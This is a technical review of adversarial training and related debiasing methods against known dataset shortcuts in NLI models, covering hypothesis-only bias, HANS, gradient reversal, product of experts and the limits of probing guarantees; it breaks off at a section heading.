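# Adversarial training against known shortcuts in language models: how reliable it is and where it fails

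## Shortcuts, known bias and how reliance is measured

A text classifier learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training lets it use any feature that predicts the labels, even one that is not part of the task its developers had in mind. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and a model that relies on it fails when the data change. Adversarial training against known shortcuts is a family of methods for cases in which developers have already identified the shortcut. These methods train the model to do the task without using that feature. Their reliability depends largely on what counts as identifying a shortcut and on how developers check the result.

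*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of the general problem, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have used at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. A larger test set with the original layout would not have exposed this, because all three rules give the same answers there.

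### Natural language inference and the hypothesis-only bias

Much of the evidence on language models comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which contains 570,152 such pairs. In one pair, the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". All five annotators labelled this pair a contradiction.

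The answer should depend on both sentences, because without the premise, "The man is sleeping" could carry any of the three labels. Yet Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone and got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most frequent label (the majority baseline). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% with a neural sentence encoder. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied genres, both groups got between 52% and 56%, against a baseline of about 35%. The term "hypothesis-only bias" refers to the cues in the hypothesis that make this possible.

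These shortcuts come from the way people wrote the data. Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers a photo caption, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). About 2,500 workers did this repeatedly and found quick ways to do it. Most captions describe an activity, and a quick way to contradict one is to write that the person is sleeping. Another is to write that nobody is there, so a boy in a pool becomes nobody in a pool. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping" and 100% of those of "Nobody" were labelled contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trace other cues to the instructions, whose worked example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors". The example probably primed workers to use words like these, which are typical of entailed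 hypotheses in SNLI. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer and to add a purpose or a cause.

No single cue explains much of the 67%. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must be combining many weak cues. Some of these cues are also hard to call illegitimate. "Animal" does follow from "dog", and a hypothesis-only model can exploit this without having learned anything false about English.

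The bias appears in several datasets, including data not written by crowd workers, although its size varies. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and found that the hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six, with the largest relative gains where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. Language models also appear to reproduce the bias when they write NLI data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 0.72 on SNLI and 0.88 on pairs that GPT-4 had written. Careful construction can avoid at least the simplest forms of the bias. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, models without the premise scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

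### What it means to know a shortcut

A known bias is a shortcut that developers can specify in advance. They can do so in at least four ways, which require different amounts of knowledge.

The most direct way to identify a known shortcut is to label the unwanted feature on every example. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used tweets labeled with the author's race, gender or age, and tried to train text classifiers whose internal representations would not reveal these attributes. With such labels, developers can name the attribute and check it in each example.

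NLI data carry no such label for hypotheses written in a hurry, but developers do have a partial input, the hypothesis without its premise. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the bias as latent and defines it as whatever allows a classifier to predict the NLI label from the hypothesis alone. With this definition, nobody has to list the biased words, but it is less precise because it covers legitimate cues such as "animal" along with accidental ones such as "sleeping".

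To turn the partial input into a score, developers train a bias-only model on the shortcut alone and record how confidently it gets each example right. They then train the main model so that examples the shortcut already solves contribute less to its learning. Product of experts is the best-known version of this method. The score is only as good as the bias-only model. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the hypothesis-only model had an average confidence of 0.84 on the cues for contradiction ("not", "nobody", "no", "never") but 0.58 on those for entailment, so a method that weights examples by this confidence will correct for some cues more strongly than others.

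Finally, developers can write examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer. They need a specific hypothesis about what the model is doing, and their examples cover only the shortcuts they thought of. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) makes the same criticism of dataset cleaning in general, which addresses the biases people have recognised but may leave statistical ones that are hard for humans to spot.

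The word "adversarial" has two senses in this literature, and Belinkov and colleagues use both in one paper. In the first, the adversary is a second classifier. It takes the encoder's representation (the vector into which the model turns a sentence) and tries to predict the bias from it, or the label from biased input, while the encoder learns to make it fail, usually by gradient reversal. In the second, the training examples are adversarial. Belinkov and colleagues replaced some premises with random ones from elsewhere in the data and penalised the model for still predicting the original label; other researchers add examples built to defeat a particular cue. The first method aims to change what the representation contains and the second aims to change the model's answers, and either change could in principle happen without the other.

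### Three measurements

Accuracy on ordinary test data is the most widely reported measure, but it is the least informative about how much a model relies on shortcuts. The SNLI test set came from the same workers following the same instructions as the training set, so the same shortcuts work on both, and a model can score highly while relying heavily on them. A drop in accuracy after debiasing is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost either a shortcut that helped it or an ability that the task needs. Ordinary accuracy can still show how much a debiasing method lowers performance on data like the training data.

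A challenge set is a test set in which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer or no help. Gururangan and colleagues made one, SNLI-hard, from the SNLI test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. They labelled the examples it got right "easy". The best of the three full NLI models they tested scored 86.5% on the whole test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The other two had gaps of 21 and 23 points. These models were given the premise, so the gap is evidence about their own reliance on the shortcut, whereas the 67% scored by a model without the premise shows only that the cues are in the data. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses the gap between easy and hard examples to measure how well a model resists the bias.

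The gap probably overstates reliance on shortcuts somewhat. Some easy examples are easy for good reasons, such as those that only require knowing that a dog is an animal. SNLI-hard also contains cues of its own. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue against contradiction. A model that had learned to reverse its old association between "no" and contradiction would do well on such a set.

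In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, the other widely used challenge set, to test their suspicion that NLI models assume entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In MultiNLI's training set, they counted 2,158 examples that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. They wrote templates for three versions of the rule. The broadest ignores word order, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower version assumes that the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, and the narrowest assumes this only for complete grammatical parts, such as the clause after "if". Each version has 10,000 examples, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them.

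BERT, a pretrained language model that was then state of the art, scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, it was nearly perfect when the correct answer was entailment. When it was non-entailment, BERT and the three other models mostly scored below 10%, with chance at 50%, and BERT got every example wrong in which the subject and object swap places. Crowd workers got only 76% of HANS right, but they did about equally well on entailment and non-entailment examples.

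HANS results can mislead when only the overall score is reported, since a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT after ordinary training scores 52.4% overall, but on the cases where the overlap rule fails, it averages 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% for the three versions of the rule. The 9.5% also varied between three training runs by about as much as its own size, so a single run is weak evidence. Results can also mislead when every gain is credited to the debiasing method, because training length and pretraining can affect scores too. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the customary three, raised HANS scores significantly in every setting. Du and colleagues cite a gap of around 20% on HANS between BERT and RoBERTa, a model of similar design with different pretraining. A comparison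 is therefore weak evidence about a debiasing method unless it holds training length and the pretrained model fixed.

The third measurement checks whether the encoder still carries the bias. Researchers freeze the encoder after training, put a new classifier on top and train it to recover the bias. They need this retrained probe because the encoder was trained to defeat the original adversary, so that adversary's failure is weak evidence that the bias is gone. Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier did noticeably better. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, train 20 new classifiers from different starting points and report the best result. Even then, a low result shows only that classifiers of the kind tried recover little of the bias.

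High probe accuracy is hard to interpret because a probe can recover information that was no help in training the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the representations of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models trained on ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors at the input. In one architecture, starting from random vectors instead reduced it from 82% to 61%. Belinkov and colleagues found a similar result with the hypothesis-only bias, where a classifier on top of an encoder with random weights reached 63.26%. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available to whatever comes after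 the encoder. Finding out whether the model's answers depend on that information requires testing its behaviour, and a challenge set is better suited to that.

### Four situations

All three measurements concern a shortcut as it was originally specified. Later data may differ from that specification in several ways, and a method that handles one difference may not handle another.

- The shortcut stays as it was. "Nobody" still occurs in hypotheses, and still goes with contradiction as often as it did in training. A model that never gave up the cue loses nothing here.

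- Its correlation with the label changes. The word is the same but predicts the label less well, or predicts a different one, as "no" does in SNLI-hard. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) sets this up with exact numbers in an image task: a digit has its usual colour in 70% of training images and in 10% of test images, which, with ten colours, makes colour useless.

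- Its form changes. A writer empties the pool with "there isn't a soul in the water", and the cue survives in words that the training examples did not contain. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) separates this kind of change, in which the wording alters and the meaning does not, from correlations between cues and labels; one of its cases is an emoji in place of the word "man".

- A different shortcut is at work. The image task just mentioned has seven at once, among them background colour, texture and the digit's position. In NLI the obvious pair is the hypothesis-only bias and word overlap. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot compute it, however well it is trained. A model could satisfy a hypothesis-only adversary, defeat every retrained probe of the same kind, and still answer "entailment" whenever the words match.

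The last possibility also matters for current systems, because their developers seldom have a full list of cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed whole classes of words from test items or scrambled the word order. It found the same shortcut pattern in all eight large language models it tested, on items that were new to the models.

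## How a model is trained against a known shortcut

When developers have a cue in mind, they can train the encoder against an adversary. In an example from Belinkov and colleagues, the premise is "A man is doing tricks on a skateboard", the hypothesis is "Nobody is doing tricks", and the label is contradiction. The word "Nobody" is enough to predict the label. If the training works, the hypothesis vector alone will no longer be enough, and the model will need the premise.

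### One training step

The network has an encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector; a task classifier, which receives both vectors; and an adversary, which receives only the hypothesis vector. Both classifiers output a probability for each of the three labels. With invented probabilities, one training step on the skateboard pair goes like this:

1. The encoder produces the two vectors.
2. The task classifier gives contradiction a probability of 0.7. The task loss is the negative natural logarithm of that number, 0.36.
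3. The adversary gives contradiction a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.51.
4. Backpropagation works out the gradient of each loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if a given parameter went up slightly.
5. The task classifier's parameters move so as to reduce the task loss, and the adversary's parameters move so as to reduce the adversary's loss. The encoder's parameters move so as to reduce the task loss and increase the adversary's loss.

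Standard training software updates every parameter to reduce the loss, so step 5 needs a workaround to make the encoder increase the adversary's loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the usual one, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the encoder's vector to the adversary unchanged in the forward pass, then multiplies the adversary's gradient by a negative number in the backward pass before it reaches the encoder. The adversary's parameters come after the layer, so their gradient keeps its sign and the adversary is still trained to reduce its own loss.

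The adversary has to keep improving, because its loss measures how much bias is left in the vector only if it is a good classifier. An encoder can easily defeat an adversary that has stopped learning, for example by giving "Nobody" the kind of vector that the adversary associates with entailment. The information would still be in the vector, and the adversary could recover it after a few more updates.

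A very good adversary is also a problem because it gives the right label a probability near 1, where its loss is nearly flat. The encoder then gets a weak training signal just when its vectors carry the most bias. Ganin and Lempitsky, who used a two-class adversary, tried training the encoder to reduce the adversary's loss on swapped labels. This can give stronger gradients early in training, but they saw no significant improvement. *Domain-Invariant Feature Distillation for Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2019) replaces gradient reversal with alternating minimisation, on the grounds that this makes training more stable.

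### The objective and its sign

Let $\theta_e$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_a$ be the parameters of the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. The training then searches for a solution to

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_c}\;\max_{\theta_a}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta_e,\theta_c)-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_e,\theta_a)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number, the adversarial strength. This is a minimax objective: some parameters minimise it while others maximise it. The adversary's loss has a minus sign in front of it, so when the adversary maximises the whole expression, it minimises its own loss. The encoder minimises the expression, and therefore increases that loss. With a learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

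$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_e}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_e}\right)$$

$$\theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_c},\qquad \theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_a}$$

Some papers subtract the adversarial loss and others add it, but the difference is usually just notation. Stacey and colleagues write out the minimax problem and subtract the loss. Belinkov and colleagues add it because their adversarial loss already contains the reversal layer, which reverses the sign of the gradient passed to the encoder during backpropagation. Ganin and Lempitsky give both forms, and both lead to the updates above.

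An implementation of the method must use only one minus sign, which the reversal layer already supplies. The longer journal version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), has a formula that also subtracts the loss containing that layer. Taken literally, the formula would train the adversary to get worse and the encoder to make the adversary's task easier. The paper's update rules are correct, so this is probably a notation error.

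The strength is also hard to compare across papers because they define it differently. Stacey and colleagues multiply the task loss by $1-\lambda$ and the average loss of several adversaries by $\lambda$. Their 0.5 gives the two losses equal weight, as a strength of 1 does in the objective above, and their 0.9 gives the adversaries nine times the weight of the task. Belinkov and colleagues use one setting to multiply the whole adversarial loss and another to multiply only the reversed gradient. Both scale the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so setting each to 0.05, the lowest value they tried, multiplies that gradient by only 0.0025.

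### What the strength does to one parameter

Suppose that for one encoder parameter, the gradient of the task loss is 0.2 and the gradient of the adversary's loss is 0.5. Both are positive, so lowering the parameter would reduce both losses. We would expect this if the parameter helps encode a shortcut, since both classifiers can use the shortcut. With gradient reversal, the encoder's gradient for this parameter is $0.2-0.5\lambda$.

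At a strength of 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.15. The parameter still goes down, three quarters as far as it would without an adversary, and this lowers the adversary's loss. At a strength of 1, the gradient is −0.3 and the parameter goes up. With a learning rate of 0.1, it rises by 0.03, which increases the adversary's loss by about 0.015 and the task loss by about 0.006. The direction changes at a strength of 0.4, where the two gradients cancel out.

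So a weak adversary can slow the learning of a shortcut without stopping it, while a strong one can make the model worse at the task. This conflict arises only when the two gradients have the same sign. If the adversary's gradient were −0.5, reversing it would add to the task gradient, and the same update would serve both aims at any adversary strength. These numbers change after every step, so the example describes a single update, not the final result of training.

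Ganin and Lempitsky did not keep the strength fixed. An adversary that has just started learning gives a noisy signal, so they raised the strength from 0 towards 1 according to

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. Most of the rise comes early: the strength is 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Ganin and colleagues add that they used this schedule only for the encoder's update. The adversary trained at full strength throughout, so that it would learn as fast as the task classifier.

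### From domains to text

Gradient reversal was designed for a different problem, domain adaptation, in which developers have labelled data from one source and want a model that works on data from another. Ganin and Lempitsky's adversary is a domain classifier, which predicts the source of an image. If it fails, the task classifier is receiving similar features from both sources, so what it learned on one should work on the other. In one experiment, the labelled images were handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were similar digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Gradient reversal raised accuracy on the blended digits from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on their labels. The method failed to adapt a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

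*Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) applied the same idea to text, and Ganin and colleagues later combined the two lines of work. The 2014 network learned to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones. It was trained on 2,000 labelled reviews of one type of product, such as books, and 2,000 unlabelled reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances, then tested on the second type. Across twelve such pairings, it did better than a similar network without an adversary in nine, by at most 2.2 percentage points, and worse in two. These gains are small, though the network was also tiny by later standards, with a single hidden layer of 50 or 100 units.

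Other researchers then changed what the adversary predicted. *Adversarial Training in Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis* (2018), a survey, lists versions for several source domains and for several tasks at once. Elazar and Goldberg replaced the domain with the race, gender or age of a tweet's author. Belinkov and colleagues made a bigger change by replacing the domain with the NLI label.

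### Predicting an attribute and predicting the label

An adversary for a labelled attribute predicts something different from the task classifier. For example, the adversary might predict the gender of a tweet's author while the classifier predicts the tweet's sentiment. If gender and sentiment are unrelated, the encoder can in principle remove all information about gender without losing anything it needs to predict sentiment.

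Belinkov and colleagues' adversary predicts the same labels as the task classifier (entailment, contradiction or neutral), but without using the premise. If the training fully succeeded and the three labels were equally common, the adversary would do no better than guessing, with a loss of 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), while the premise and hypothesis vectors together would still determine the label. This is possible in principle because a hypothesis such as "The man is sleeping" can be uninformative on its own but determine the label when combined with a premise.

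The reversed gradient also acts on legitimate cues such as "animal". *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) criticizes the method because it can hurt the full model by removing information from the encoder that NLI requires. The paper attributes the lower accuracy of Belinkov and colleagues' adversarially trained model on SNLI-hard, where removing the bias should have helped, to this loss of information. An attribute adversary has the same problem when the attribute is correlated with the task label, but in that case developers can at least measure the correlation.

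A partial-input adversary also needs a vector that depends on the partial input alone. Belinkov and colleagues had such a vector because they used InferSent, an older architecture that encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately. BERT usually reads the two sentences together, and its vectors mix them from the first layers on. Developers would have to run BERT again on the hypothesis alone, and whatever they removed from those vectors might still be in the vectors the model uses for the task.

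Some shortcuts, such as word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, are not contained in any one part of the input. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, wanted to train against word overlap, among other shortcuts, but could not directly apply existing partial-input adversaries to it. They also did not want to erase such features from the representation, because the task needs them. For example, a model has to notice that the premise and the hypothesis both mention a doctor and an actor before it can work out who paid whom.

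### Using the same knowledge without an adversary

Clark and colleagues' alternative leaves the representation alone and changes how much the model learns from each example. They first train a bias-only model, which can be any predictor that captures the shortcut. For overlap in NLI it uses features of the words that the two sentences share, and for questions about images it sees only the type of question, such as "How many...". They then freeze it and train the main model in combination with it, using a product of experts. If $b$ and $p$ are the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to the labels, the combined prediction is

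$$\hat p=\text{softmax}(\log p+\log b)$$

The method multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the products to sum to 1. It computes the loss on $\hat p$ but updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone after training.

Suppose that the bias-only model is given "Nobody is doing tricks" and assigns the right label, contradiction, a probability of 0.9. The main model is untrained and assigns each label one third, so its loss on its own would be 1.10. Multiplying the bias-only model's probabilities by a uniform distribution leaves them unchanged after normalization. The combined prediction is therefore 0.9 and the loss falls to 0.105, so the main model has little to gain from this example.

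Example reweighting is a simpler way to get a similar effect. It multiplies the main model's loss on each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right label. In this case, that weight is 0.1. The table shows the same calculation for an example where the bias-only model assigns equal probability to every label, and for one where it assigns high probability to a wrong label. In every row, the main model assigns equal probability to every label.

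| Bias-only probability of the right label | Ordinary loss | Product-of-experts loss | Reweighting factor | Reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.105 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

At this point, the two methods are about equally strong in favouring examples that break the shortcut over those that follow it, but they differ more as the main model improves. Suppose the main model now gives the right label 0.8 in the last row and splits the rest evenly, while the bias-only model still puts 0.9 on one wrong label and 0.05 on each of the others. The gradient on the right label's score would be 0.2 in ordinary training and 0.19 with reweighting. In the product of experts it is still 0.70, because the combined prediction for the right label is only 0.30. This gradient becomes small only when the main model is confident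 enough to outweigh the bias-only model's mistake.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use both ideas, with two differences. They train the bias-only model at the same time as the main one, and block its gradient from reaching any encoder that the two share. Without that block, training the bias-only model would also train the shared encoder to represent the shortcut, which the bias-only model is meant to capture separately. They also raise the reweighting factor to a power, 2 by default. A factor of 0.1 then becomes 0.01, so examples that the shortcut solves have almost no effect on training.

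#### Where these methods go wrong

The probabilistic justification for the product of experts assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by planting shortcuts in MultiNLI. They put a token in front of each hypothesis and gave the bias-only model only that token. In the version that broke the assumption, a second token at the end of the hypothesis indicated whether the first was informative or random. The main model could see both. When the first token was marked as random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token pointed to, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's mistakes, and it continued to do so after the bias-only model was removed.

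Their remedy, the learned mixin, has the main model estimate how reliable the bias-only model is on each example and weight $\log b$ accordingly. This brought the average in the same test to 34.5%, close to the correct value. But the main model sometimes set the weight to zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

Reweighting failed on another planted shortcut, a token that matched the right label only 3% of the time and so mainly ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and had almost no effect. Reweighting needs at least some examples on which the shortcut clearly fails, whereas the product of experts does not depend on differences in weight between examples.

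#### Lower confidence instead of less training

These methods lower accuracy on ordinary data. Most SNLI examples can be solved from the hypothesis alone, and a method that gives those examples less weight also gives less weight to whatever else the model could learn from them. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularisation to avoid this.

Du and colleagues' version of the method uses an ordinarily trained teacher model as well as the bias-only model. It flattens the teacher's predictions more for examples that the shortcut solves more easily, and trains the main model to reproduce the flattened predictions. One way to flatten a prediction is to raise each probability to the power of one minus the bias-only model's probability for the right label, then rescale the results to sum to 1. If the teacher gives three labels probabilities of 0.98,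 0.01 and 0.01, and the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9, the new targets are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28.

The example keeps its full weight in training, but the main model should end up only 44% sure of the answer. If its confidence rises above that, the loss pushes it back down. Neither the product of experts nor reweighting would do this. Utama and colleagues report a gain of 7 percentage points on HANS with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

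### Why developers use what they know

All of these methods require someone to have identified the shortcut. Relying on that knowledge is a serious limitation, but it is also most of their appeal. Domain adaptation needs at least unlabelled examples from the data the model will later be used on. Clark et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. assume that no such data are available and rely on knowledge of the shortcut instead. Their methods therefore let developers keep using a large dataset with known faults rather than pay for a new one that may have faults of its own. If someone discovers another cue, developers can add a bias-only model for it and retrain without changing the data.

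Knowing the shortcut also lets developers identify which parameters or examples should change, which they couldn't do from the general goal of robustness alone. A bias-only model assigns a number to every training example, and developers can look at the examples with high numbers to see whether it has picked up the cue they had in mind. Those numbers then determine how strongly each example influences the main model's training. In the table above, the reweighting factor is more than nine times as large for the example that breaks the shortcut as for the one that follows it. An adversary is similarly targeted, because it produces a gradient wherever the encoder's vectors help to predict the bias.

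Because developers know which shortcut they are trying to remove, they can test whether it is gone. Anyone who can describe the overlap rule can write sentences that break it, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. Clark and colleagues tested their ensembles on five datasets, each with a test set on which the known bias no longer worked, and the ensembles did better than ordinarily trained models on all five.

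Tests such as HANS are not fully independent of the training they evaluate. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' bias-only model for HANS includes a feature for each of the three overlap rules that HANS tests for. A higher HANS score is therefore good evidence that training reduced reliance on those rules, but much weaker evidence that the trained model reasons better about sentences in general.

Tuning on the test data adds to the problem. Clark and colleagues report that they chose the strength of the learned mixin's penalty on the test set because they had no separate data with a similar shift. For a fair comparison, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the exponent in their reweighting the same way. This raised their HANS score from 69.3% to 72.0%, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training, so more than a quarter of the final gain came from a choice that developers could not have made without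 the test set.

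## What theory guarantees and where the guarantee stops

A short proof shows that, under ideal conditions, adversarial training can produce an encoder that leaves the adversary nothing to learn from. Unlike test scores, this result doesn't depend on which test set developers choose or how they tune. However, many failures in practice involve a violation of one of the proof's assumptions.

### The ideal case

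Hold the encoder fixed. Let $R$ be the representation that the adversary receives and $B$ its target, which may be a cue, an author's gender or the NLI label. If the adversary gives $B$ the probability $q(B\mid R)$ and the true probability is $p(B\mid R)$, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(B\mid R)] = H(B\mid R)+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)\big]$$

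The first term is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about $B$ that remains for someone who knows $R$ and the true probabilities. The second measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the best possible adversary has a loss of $H(B\mid R)$.

Suppose that 90% of the hypotheses with a certain vector are contradictions and each of the other two labels accounts for 5%. The lowest possible average loss on them is 0.39. An adversary that assigns a probability of 0.6 to contradiction and 0.2 to each of the other labels has an average loss of 0.62. The extra 0.23 comes from the adversary's own error, but the training objective rewards the encoder for all of it.

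Now let the encoder change. $H(B\mid R)$ cannot exceed $H(B)$, the uncertainty without any representation, and the two are equal only if $R$ and $B$ are independent. So a perfect encoder leaves even the best adversary with nothing better than the overall frequencies of $B$. Putting the best adversary's loss into the minimax objective gives, apart from a constant,

$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_c}\; L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\, I(R;B),\qquad I(R;B)=H(B)-H(B\mid R)$$

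where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that $R$ reveals about $B$. If some encoder reaches the lowest possible task loss while revealing nothing, it is a solution at every positive strength. If no encoder does, the best solution may be a compromise, with the adversary above chance even in theory.

### What has to hold

The guarantee requires that the adversary can represent the true probabilities and that it reaches them for every encoder that comes up during training. A linear adversary cannot do this when the representation encodes the bias nonlinearly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries because they do not fully capture the nonlinear dependence between a representation and the unwanted attribute.

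Training also has to find the solution. Gradient reversal updates the encoder and the adversary together, and the entropy argument doesn't show that this process converges. Newer theory has the same gap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that perfect reconstruction and independence are together enough to defeat every nonlinear predictor, but notes that its training procedure may not produce representations that meet those conditions.

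Entropy is defined over a whole population, but developers have only a sample, so an encoder can make $R$ and $B$ independent on the training sentences and leave them dependent on new ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this error for methods that edit a finished representation with a linear map. When the original signal is strong, the remaining squared difference between the group averages is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so doubling the dimensions requires about twice as much data to keep this difference the same. The paper also notes that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit such an edit scores at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence about new data.

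Even with unlimited data, independence holds only for the distribution that produced the data. For example, an encoder might give the same vector to equal numbers of hypotheses with "Nobody" (contradiction), hypotheses with "outdoors" (entailment) and neutral hypotheses. The adversary then gets a third of them right. If later data contain twice as many of the "Nobody" hypotheses, half the hypotheses with that vector are contradictions, even though the encoder has not changed.

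### A cue that neither vector reveals alone

Stacey and colleagues write that if a classifier retrained as a probe cannot relearn the bias from the representations, this guarantees that a model using those representations and that classifier will not be influenced by the bias. Their closing section restates this for linear classifiers.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, explains the reasoning behind claims of this kind. A network's output cannot contain more information about a concept than its input does, so if no sufficiently expressive classifier can predict the concept from the input, the network cannot use it. This is correct, but "the input" must include everything the network receives. In the model that Stacey and colleagues trained, the adversaries and probes receive only the hypothesis vector, while the task classifier also receives the premise vector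 and the difference and elementwise product of the two vectors.

That difference is enough for a counterexample. Let $C$ be 1 if the hypothesis contains a giveaway such as "Nobody" and 0 otherwise. Let $T$ be a bit for the topic, which the premise and hypothesis share, say 1 for outdoor scenes and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 in half of the pairs and is unrelated to both $C$ and the label. The hypothesis vector stores $A = C \text{ XOR } T$, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and the premise vector stores $T$.

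| Cue $C$ | Topic $T$ | Hypothesis vector $A$ | Premise vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

$A$ is 1 half of the time whether or not the cue is present, because $T$ is 1 half of the time. So $A$ contains no information about the cue or the label. No adversary or retrained probe that receives only the hypothesis vector can beat chance, however large it is or however long it trains. The task classifier receives both $A$ and $T$, so it can recover the cue exactly as $C = A + T - 2AT$. Its first linear layer can compute this because the elementwise product $AT$ is already one of the classifier's inputs.

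The construction also works when one encoder processes both sentences, as in InferSent. If premises never contain the cue, $C$ is 0 for every premise, so an encoder that always stores $C \text{ XOR } T$ stores $T$ for the premise.

On the training objective, this encoder does at least as well as one that discards the cue, because the adversary's loss is at its maximum in both cases and the task classifier can still use the cue wherever that lowers the task loss. The example shows that when a probe fails to recover the cue from one vector, a model that reads two may still recover it. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find such an encoder, or how often trained models hide a cue in this way. He et al. give a closely related example, a representation that equals the attribute XOR the task label. It is independent of the attribute but reveals it to anyone who knows the label.

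An adversary that received both vectors and predicted the cue would detect the problem, but training it would require cue labels, which NLI data lack. If it predicted the NLI label instead, it would be a second task classifier, and reversing its gradient would train the encoder to fail at the task.

The claim does hold when the probe receives everything the task classifier receives, is at least as expressive as the classifier, and fails completely. Stacey and colleagues found that nonlinear probes recovered bias that linear probes had missed, so expressiveness matters in practice too.

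### What independence costs

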